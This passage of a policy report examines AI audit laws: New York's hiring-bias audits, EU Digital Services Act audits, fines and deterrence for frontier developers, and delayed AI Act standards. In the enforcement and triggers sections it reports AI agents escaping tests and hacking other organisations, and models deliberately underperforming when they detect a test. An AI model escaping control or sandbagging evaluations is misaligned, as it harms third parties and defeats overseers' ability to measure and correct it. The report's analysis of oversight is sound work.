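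Auditors also disagreed about the formula. More than half of the audits had at least one impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest one. Some auditors apparently left out certain groups when they looked for the highest rate. The impact ratio is about as simple and precise as an AI audit criterion can be, so auditors will probably disagree more over harder questions, such as whether a safeguard is adequate.

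### A regulator that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and at first it mostly waited for complaints. But an applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was required to have one, and so has little basis for a complaint.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered the law's first two years. Department staff had checked what 32 companies had published and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% never reached the department. When Gerchick and colleagues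 published their study in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to handle complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their software. The interviews matter more, because an inspector could ask how much weight a recruiter gives the score to find out whether the employer needs an audit.

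The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, prices and subscriptions, and WilmerHale advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. It is too early to tell whether more employers will publish audits as a result.

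### Auditing the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act avoids the problem of null compliance because the European Commission publicly names each service that must be audited. It was therefore easy to notice that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had still not published an audit by December 2025.

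Article 37 requires the auditor to check whether a platform meets all its duties under the act. In its *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes*, the consulting firm Deloitte, one of the auditors, counted 178 obligations in the first year. Platforms must, for example, explain how their recommender systems work and offer users a version that does not profile them. They may not show minors advertisements based on profiling. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health.

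For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend improvements and a timetable for making them. The platform then has a month to write an implementation report, which must justify any decision to reject a recommendation.

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Many already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments*. The other two auditors were FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia. Holistic AI had also produced a fifth of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

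### Better results, or fewer opinions?

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. The share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Even so, 19 of the 23 platforms and search engines received a negative overall opinion in 2025, because failing one obligation is normally enough to get one. The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish good platforms from bad ones.

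Platforms probably improved in some ways. Their compliance staff knew the law better in the second year, and no recommender system received a negative opinion, although auditors still wanted clearer explanations of how the systems weight different factors. But KPMG is one of the auditors, so it is partly reporting on the success of its own work. Four platforms were also new to the second round. More importantly, the percentages leave out every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so the share of negative opinions can fall because auditors decline to give them.

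Wikipedia's results are a reason to interpret the figures cautiously. It was the only platform with no negative opinions in the first round, but it had the highest share of them in the second, with the same auditor. The increase may be partly due to the counting method, because the auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article.

Platforms did worst on the duty to promptly tell users who report illegal content what they have decided and how to challenge the decision. On this duty, 43% of the 2025 reports gave a negative opinion. The duty is fairly concrete, and an auditor can check it by reading a sample of notices. On the much vaguer duties about systemic risk, auditors tended to write "positive with comments".

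### The same duty, tested in different ways

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors had examined three duties at four platforms in the first round:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to find | Could not get enough evidence about changes to the system during the year |
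| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Stated that the system sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
| Do not target advertisements using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted that contracts make someone else responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocks advertisements with banned keywords |

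Facebook and Instagram needed only a settings menu to pass the first test, even if choosing a different option barely changed what the user saw. TikTok's auditor gave a negative conclusion where it admitted that the evidence was incomplete, while the other platforms passed on evidence that was not obviously better. If this pattern continues, platforms will prefer auditors who say less about the limits of their work. However, Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

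Solarova and colleagues want auditors to test platforms with simulated users. For example, an auditor could set up accounts for 15-year-olds, have half of them watch football videos, and see whether those accounts then get more advertisements for football boots than the others. If they do, the platform is probably profiling minors, whatever it claims in its documents. A platform's documents and on-screen explanations can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of its recommendations to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

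Auditors don't even have an agreed result to test for when they audit systemic risks. Albert (2025) read all 19 first-round reports for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that auditors had mostly checked paperwork. The act requires platforms to assess risks before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal rules on when to do this, but none of the three named a feature that should have had an assessment. Naming one would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

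### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the only firm in the first round to give negative opinions on how a platform managed systemic risks. It found, for instance, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected those risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never provided it.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the European Commission was already investigating the same duties and might disagree with FTI. For the second round of audits, X hired BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold opinions in many cases where the Commission is investigating. BDO followed this advice, and X received no negative opinions on any obligation.

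The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. This would apply to almost any audit of a company under investigation, and an auditor can deal with it by stating what evidence the opinion rests on. Albert suspects that auditors are really worried about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Whatever the reason, the public loses an independent opinion on the duties where the Commission already suspects a problem.

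X may have had other reasons for changing firms, and the law does not require a platform to keep its auditor. But of the 19 services audited twice, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Other platforms' auditors will have noticed that the firm that reported the harshest findings lost its client.

### Enforcement and a comparison

The audits have played little visible part in enforcement. According to KPMG, by January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations. It had concluded three of these, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a €120 million fine, imposed on X in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. The Commission had opened the X case two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit, so an audit cannot have prompted it. But FTI's findings may have served as evidence in the Commission's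 separate inquiry into how X manages systemic risks, which was still open at the time.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employers whose software meets a test that they apply themselves | Very large platforms and search engines that the Commission names |
| Criteria | One formula, with no pass mark | Well over a hundred obligations, some of them very general, with three possible opinions |
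| Publication | Summary on the employer's website, with no central register | Audit report with redactions, and the platform's response |
| Supervision | A city department that relied mainly on complaints | The European Commission, which can investigate and impose large fines |

New York's law sets a precise formula for audits but is vague about which employers need them, so nobody knows how many audits are missing. In the EU, where the scope is clear and the audit criteria are vague, nearly all the audits exist, but it is often unclear what a positive opinion means. Illinois's law on frontier developers is closer to the EU's, since it covers a few large companies and has them audited against general promises. Its audits are therefore more likely to suffer from inconsistent tests than from companies deciding that the law does not apply to them, as employers in New York often do.

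Each law applied to all the companies it covers at once, which left no similar group without audits, so the comparison cannot show whether audits reduced discrimination in hiring or made platforms safer. Platforms may have improved because of the audits, because the Commission was investigating them, or because they had another year to get used to the law. In New York, the narrow definition and weak enforcement were both there from the start, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the shortage of audits.

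The city could still find out part of the answer by having the department inspect randomly chosen employers. The department could see how many of them needed an audit and didn't have one, and whether the inspected employers published more audits the following year than uninspected ones.

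## What makes a developer comply?

New York City employers who use hiring software without a bias audit risk a fine of up to $1,500 a day, but for two years the city hardly checked. In the simplest model of deterrence, a company gains by breaking a rule if the benefit is greater than the penalty times the chance of being caught. For example, an employer that saves $50,000 by skipping an audit and has a 5% chance of a $500,000 fine faces an expected fine of $25,000, so on average it gains $25,000.

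Lawmakers can change this result by raising the penalty or by making detection more likely. Audits make detection more likely.

### Eight minutes of revenue

The maximum penalties in the three state laws on frontier developers are on the order of $1 million, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November. That is about $185 million a day, or $1 million every eight minutes.

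A developer with Anthropic's revenue might promise to test, before releasing a new model, whether it helps novices in a real laboratory. If the study delayed the release by two weeks and the model would add 2% to revenue, the delay would cost the developer about $50 million. The last column shows how likely detection must be to make skipping the study unprofitable.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Time to earn it | Chance of detection needed |
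|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
| Illinois SB 315 and New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 or 23 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day, so $100 million for one violation lasting 100 days | 13 hours | 50% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; here about $2 billion | 11 days | 2.5% |

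Better auditing cannot make up for a penalty as small as Illinois's. Even if an auditor caught the company every time, the company would still be $49 million ahead after paying the fine for a first violation. The daily fines in the U.S. House bill work better because they keep growing until the company complies.

The EU figure assumes a turnover of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the European Commission's *Article 101* page says the limit depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Four such quarters would give a maximum fine of $168 million, less than one day's revenue in the same quarter of 2026. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate and take into account any commitments the developer made under the code of practice,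 so it is unlikely to impose the maximum for one missing study.

The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory lose 30% of it.

Revenue also overstates how easily these companies could pay a fine. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so a $2 billion fine would be harder to absorb than the comparison with 11 days' revenue suggests.

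### Will anyone notice?

The chance of detection is hard to estimate, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rough indication. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, someone who relied on the company's public statements would have known of at most a third of the incidents. Many of the incidents may not have broken any law.

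Sometimes the company doesn't know about a violation either. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The deterrence model assumes that a company weighs a violation in advance, but nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. Managers did decide how much to spend on monitoring, so a penalty has to influence that decision.

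Some rules could discourage a developer from monitoring its agents. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a developer that monitors its agents less will have fewer incidents to report. The EU's fines partly solve this problem because they cover negligence as well as intent.

Employees can also raise the chance of detection. Illinois forbids retaliation against staff who report violations, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The rule would not protect a salesperson who saw an email telling staff to skip the laboratory study. Large developers must also give covered staff an anonymous way to report problems internally, and update them every month on the investigation. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower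 Protections* that late amendments to California's law narrowed the group of employees who qualify for protection.

In the EU, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies are well placed to notice poor documentation, but not to notice that the developer never carried out a study.

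### Penalties other than fines

A company can pay a fine and continue the conduct that led to it, whereas a court order forbids that conduct. The FRONTIER Act would let the U.S. Attorney General seek both fines and court orders. State attorneys general who opt into the system could do the same, so a developer could still face enforcement if the U.S. Attorney General were reluctant to act.

The bill's harshest penalties are for disobeying an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violators can be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. A provisional order can last 45 days, so the fines for one continuing violation would come to at most $450 million. A model that brought in half of Anthropic's revenue would earn about $4.2 billion in that time, so a company that looked only at the money would keep it running. But anyone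 who wilfully violates the order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably matter more to the executives than the fine.

Executives can face civil claims too. Florida's lawsuit of 1 June 2026 names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Department of Legal Affairs wants the court to hold Altman personally liable for harm that ChatGPT caused people in the state. The case concerns a consumer product, not a frontier AI framework, but a judgment against Altman would give other chief executives a reason to ask more questions before a release.

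Losing access to a market could cost a large developer more than any fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the Commission's power to keep a model off the market in urgent cases, before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. If a developer with Anthropic's revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, a ban on all its models would cost it about $37 million a day. The loss would exceed the $2 billion fine after 55 days. But a ban would also deprive European companies and public bodies of the models, so the Commission will probably save this power for serious cases.

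California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Although this penalty grows with the gain, it can still be too small to deter a violation, because a company that isn't caught keeps its profits. For example, a company that gains $50 million and has a 50% chance of being caught and losing only that amount still expects to make $25 million. The court would have to add another $50 million to the penalty to remove the incentive.

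Reputation is the hardest of these to measure. A published audit can embarrass a developer if enough of it is left unredacted. But customers can only punish a developer by leaving, and they have less reason to leave if its rivals have the same problem. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson made a similar point about the lawsuit, saying it singled out one company for a challenge that every major lab had identified.

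### The cases now open

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand the same access to a model that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators are doing. Private auditors mostly have to negotiate for such terms. The Commission may also appoint outside experts as evaluators, after considering any contracts those experts had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

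In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

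Both incidents happened during internal testing, and the AI Act exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing in October whether the Act applied. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption does cover them, the law has a large gap, because developers test their most dangerous models internally before release.

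Even a successful case will take time. A developer gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and can then challenge a fine in the EU Court of Justice. The Commission normally has five years from the violation to impose a fine, but each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to ten years in total. The model would probably be obsolete by then.

The US Federal Trade Commission is using its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

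California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleging that the company ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. The state is seeking court orders to change the company's conduct and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total depends on how the court counts violations. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000, but if the court counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, each would owe $2.5 billion.

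California's frontier AI law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Illinois law may have a similar gap. According to Latham & Watkins, it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if the loss causes death or injury, although deceiving the developer's monitoring can count separately. The FRONTIER Act includes any loss of control.

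All these cases followed incidents or complaints about harm, and none was brought to punish a company for failing an audit. In Illinois, a bad audit report would be evidence for the Attorney General, who would have to prove in court that the developer broke the law. The FRONTIER Act would likewise fine a developer for departing from its own framework, whether or not an auditor had found the departure. In the EU, by contrast, a company that needs a notified body's approval for its face-recognition software cannot lawfully sell the software without it. A company that fails the assessment therefore loses sales immediately, without the authorities having to win a case first.

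### Certificates that customers ask for

Customers can pressure developers without going to court. Many large companies won't buy online software unless the seller has a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how the seller protects its customers' data. The accountants' joint offering for AI agents pairs this report with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly tests, so buyers also learn something about how the product behaves.

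In the deterrence model, a buyer who asks for a certificate will certainly notice if the seller doesn't have one, and the penalty is the lost sale. If certification costs $100,000 and a bank's contract is worth $2 million, the seller has enough reason to get certified even if no regulator requires it.

But buyers mainly want protection from their own losses. A bank cares whether an agent might leak its customers' data or delete its files. It has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less useful to a stranger trying to grow a virus. Customer demand is therefore likely to improve security and reliability more than it reduces catastrophic risk.

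Insurers have a stronger reason to insist on good tests, because they pay when an insured agent causes damage. They could charge less for certified agents and compare the certificates with later claims, which would show whether certification predicts fewer losses. This would work for common accidents, but a catastrophe is too rare to appear in the claims data and could cost more than an insurer can pay.

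Governments can apply the same pressure when they buy AI. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audit requirements on AI developers, but would let them set rules for the AI they buy. Even if Illinois lost its audit law, it could still refuse to buy from a developer that had not been audited.

The organisations that promote certificates also earn money from them. Accountants sell SOC 2 examinations, the company behind AIUC-1 is trying to establish its product, and Desai's firm sells AI assurance. They benefit if buyers see a certificate as essential, whether or not it prevents harm. Desai warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers, but if buyers check only that a certificate exists, developers have a reason to look for the cheapest and least demanding assessor.

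## When should standards and audit duties be fixed?

A fine deters nobody until the duty it enforces applies, so lawmakers also have to decide when each duty starts. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, explains why this is hard. While a technology is new, society can still steer it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

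*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Because AI changes quickly, an early rule may entrench an ineffective policy, while waiting may leave society open to serious harm. Singer and colleagues add the risk of getting stuck with a bad rule to Collingridge's main worry, which was that society would get stuck with a bad technology.

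The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that governments have usually managed new technologies well when the harm arose in a familiar way. Regulation often arrived late, as it did for cars, but it caught up. Such a delay is acceptable only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

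Hiring software is one of the easier cases. The software is new, but people have measured discrimination in hiring for decades, so a legislature could limit the gap in selection rates between groups now and correct the limit later. It is much harder to know what to require for a model that might escape its developer's control, and a mistake in those requirements could be impossible to correct.

However, early control can sometimes work despite poor knowledge. Engineers could not reliably calculate the risk of a reactor accident, yet the article counts civilian nuclear power as a success. The industry had few sites, competent operators and wide agreement on strict precautions. Frontier AI similarly has few developers, but there is no wide agreement on strict precautions for it.

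### How the EU missed its dates

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and gave them until April 2025. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In September 2024 the standards bodies reported "significant delays", according to the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025). In April 2025 they told Kroet (2025), a reporter for Euronews, that the work would probably run into 2026. A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that the Commission might offer "alternative solutions" if necessary.

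In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request, partly because the old one reflected the draft law. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, although CEN and CENELEC had already said they would not finish that year. The standards bodies' presentation to the Council of the EU in September gave the deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the decision.

The Commission could have written common specifications itself, but in October 2025 its officials told EU lawmakers that they had neither the time nor the resources (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*). A fallback that takes years to prepare is of little use unless work on it starts before the main plan fails.

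CEN and CENELEC then tried to speed up the work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures their technical boards adopted on 14–16 October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies could publish it without a formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

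CMS's law firm note *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several members of the AI committee warned that this would weaken consensus and could have serious unintended consequences. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reports opposition from several key people in the work. The delayed drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement was hardest to reach. The plan to postpone comments is particularly risky because someone might point out an error in a bias test during the enquiry and still see it in the published standard. If the Commission listed that standard, a provider that relied on the test would get a presumption of conformity. According to ETUC, the committee's chair responded to the concerns by drawing up a plan for carrying out the measures.

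In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk AI. The final law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have started. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union explained in the recitals that both the standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late.

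CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, ten weeks after providers' duties were originally due to start. Without the postponement, providers would have had to comply before the Commission had listed any standards for the Act.

The others are further behind. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) shows that in July the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were in public consultation, while those on bias and data had not reached that stage. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date for the risk standard, and CEN plans to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027. Both dates miss the fast track's target and fall after 28 February 2027, when the Commission's 2025 request expires. EN 18286 took three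 months to go from adoption to listing. At that pace, providers would have the listed logging standard about three months before they must comply.

The delay also lets more systems avoid the rules. If a company puts its hiring software on sale in November 2027, it can keep selling it after December without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company that wants to avoid the requirements therefore has a reason to launch early and describe later updates as minor.

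### Did the law come too early?

One explanation is that lawmakers set duties before anyone knew how to meet them. Smith writes that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no state of the art. The request also came more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts began work on requirements that could still change.

Another explanation is that people write standards only when they have to. JTC 21 had existed for two years before the request, and even by mid-2025 most of its published documents were international texts it had adopted. At the committee's meeting in November 2025, the Commission was still calling for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

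Lateness alone cannot settle the question. Smith points out that a revision of the European cement standard has dragged on for more than a decade, even though engineers know a great deal about cement. The order in which the AI standards appeared is more informative, and it fits the first explanation. The working group on quality management, which could draw on companies' decades of experience with such systems, agreed unanimously on its draft in October 2025. The drafts on bias and data, where researchers still disagree about what to measure, came last.

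The second is partly right too, since the committee would probably not have written EN 18286 without a request. But the work did not depend on a start date in August 2026. The drafts on risk and logging went to public enquiry in May 2026, six months after the Commission had proposed the delay. The request seems to have got the experts to start writing, and the deadline seems to have added pressure without giving them the knowledge they lacked.

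The EU could therefore have given each duty its own date. The duty to have a quality management system might have started soon after the Commission listed EN 18286, and the duties on bias and data later. Companies would have objected to revising their procedures each time another standard came out. That is a drawback, but probably a smaller one than leaving all the duties on hold for 16 months.

Lawmakers can act quickly when they know exactly what they want to forbid. Regulation 2026/1744 also bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm Cooley, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the regulation was adopted. Nobody needs a standard to recognise an app sold for undressing people in photographs, though people will still disagree about whether a general image generator has "reasonable and adequate"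 safeguards.

### A date or a condition?

Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were available, with a limit to prevent indefinite delay, according to Baker Botts' *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that businesses would have no firm date to plan for. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. American laws and bills use both methods.

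| Duty | What starts it | Date | What happens if preparations are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties, as proposed in November 2025 | Confirmation that standards are available, plus six months | Variable, with a latest date | The duties wait, up to the limit |
| EU high-risk duties, final law | Fixed date | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Providers comply without standards, or lawmakers postpone again |
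| Illinois audits of frontier developers | Fixed date | 1 January 2028 | Auditors choose their own criteria |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment of very large developers | First licensed assessor with room for a client, plus one year | Unknown; the bill is not law | The duty waits |
| White House Accord, hiring of an auditor | Fixed date | 31 December 2026 | Auditors may start before the companies have minimum standards for their controls |

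Making a duty conditional prevents the law from demanding something impossible, but it gives power to whoever decides whether the condition has been met. Under the FRONTIER Act, an administration that disliked the assessments could delay them by being slow to license assessors. Developers could also benefit from delay, and would have little reason to help new assessors qualify. The yearly compliance audits are harder to delay this way because the firms that do them need no licence.

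A fixed date is harder to block quietly, since somebody has to change the law. It also gives audit firms a reason to hire, because they know when clients will need audits. But the EU has shown that legislators will move a date when companies cannot comply, and an audit firm that hired early for August 2026 would have lost money. The next date will be less believable as a result.

The best arrangement is probably for a duty to begin when a condition is met, with a latest start date and a fallback. For instance, Illinois could have made audits compulsory six months after a state agency approved a set of criteria or in January 2028, whichever came first, with the agency's own interim criteria if no others existed. The agency would need staff to write those criteria well before 2028, or it would be in the same position as the Commission in October 2025.

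### Three years for a standard, three months for a model

EN 18286 was adopted a little over three years after the Commission requested it. The risk management standard will take about as long if it comes out in March 2027, since work on it began in April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. AI developers release new models much faster. The published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, were only about nine weeks apart. A developer that replaced its best model every three months would release about twelve models in the time it takes to write one standard.

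The gap matters less for some standards than for others. A requirement to name the person who can stop a release should still make sense after twelve new models, whereas a set of virology questions may be useless after two because the models answer them all correctly. The draft risk standard avoids the problem by requiring providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, without itself specifying the level. It will therefore go out of date slowly, but it leaves the main decision to the provider.

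Even basic definitions need updating. ISO and IEC published their standard on AI terminology in 2022, and by October 2025 their committee was planning an amendment to cover AI agents. In Europe, the rush to finish the standards for the AI Act made it harder to take on new topics. In September 2025, CEN and CENELEC stopped registering AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the enquiries on the requested standards were over.

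A law can allow for this by putting each requirement in the kind of document that suits it. The duty to be audited belongs in the statute, and slow-changing matters such as record-keeping can go in a standard. Tests and pass marks should go in guidance that a public agency can revise within weeks. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in about seven weeks, so outside experts can keep up with releases if they don't need more than twenty countries to agree. But the agency could also use this power to loosen tests quickly, so it should have to publish its reasons for any change.

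### Disclosure first, audits later

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and report incidents before the state decides whether to require more. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which calls it "trust but verify". Singer and colleagues see it as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because disclosure produces information lawmakers can use to write better rules.

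This is a sensible first step, since disclosure rules are fairly cheap and easy to change. But the state needs people who can read the reports, a common format for comparing developers, and a way to pick out the serious incidents. Singer and colleagues say California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about such incidents. Without independent checks, the evidence is also limited to what developers choose to disclose, and they have good reason to leave out anything that would support stricter rules.

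The second step may also never come, given that California's legislators dropped yearly audits from SB 53 itself. A legislature that intends to learn from disclosure should say in the law who will review the evidence, when they will do it, and what will happen if nobody does. Otherwise, developers that oppose audits only have to block a new bill.

### Duties that start with a dangerous ability

Holden Karnofsky proposed another approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits in advance to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a particular dangerous ability, and to delay release or further development if they are not. People who disagree about when such an ability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does. A developer that never builds a dangerous model bears little of the burden.

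The same form could work for audits. A law might require that if a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, an independent assessor must find the safeguards adequate before release. The difficulty is timing. Suppose a developer tests for this ability every three months and an assessment takes four months. If the model gains the ability just after a test, seven months pass before the assessor reports. Either lawmakers have to set the trigger well below the dangerous level, or the developer has to hold the model back until the assessment is done.

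Such a trigger also requires a test that still works when it is needed. Models can become too capable for a test to measure, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, or deliberately score below their ability when they detect a test. If the developer runs the test itself, it in effect decides whether it will be audited.

Lawmakers have mostly used computing power as the trigger instead, and anyone with access to the training records can check it. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a better training method can produce the same ability with less computing. The UCLA article notes that scientists easily got around clumsy legal limits on cloning and stem-cell research, and developers could do the same with a fixed threshold. Computing power is therefore best used to determine which developers must run the tests, and the results should determine what they must do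 next.

The assessors must also be in place before the trigger is reached. A developer cannot take just a week to hire a team that has security clearance and knows its systems, so the law would need to make the developer choose an assessor in advance, much as companies appoint a financial auditor before their accounts are ready.

### Interim codes, revisions and sunset clauses

The EU used an interim Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The drafters finished it in less than a year, largely because they did not need a vote by national standards bodies, but it gives developers less legal certainty than a harmonised standard would.

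An interim code needs a statute that already sets out the duties, a public authority with enough expertise to judge the code, and a plan for replacing it. The Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems, so the EU's interim code may remain the main guide for frontier developers for years. The longer it lasts, the more companies will build their procedures around it.

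Scheduled revision requires someone to reconsider a rule on a set date, while a sunset clause ends the rule on that date unless lawmakers renew it. If nobody acts, the old rule continues under scheduled revision but expires under a sunset clause. This difference is important when a legislature is deadlocked, as Congress was over AI in September 2026. Audit duties with a sunset clause would then expire without a vote, giving developers what they wanted.

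Sunset clauses would work better if they applied only to the audit criteria, so that the duty to be audited continued. For example, an agency could approve a virology test for 18 months. If it had not approved a new one by then, the developer would still be audited, but the auditor would have to choose a test and defend the choice in public. This would probably embarrass the agency into acting.

Any review also needs data from before the rule took effect, especially if the rule covers every company at once, as New York's did. Illinois still has a year before its audits begin, and could use 2027 to record how often developers depart from their frameworks and how quickly they detect incidents. It could then compare those figures with the figures after two rounds of audits.

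### What becomes hard to undo

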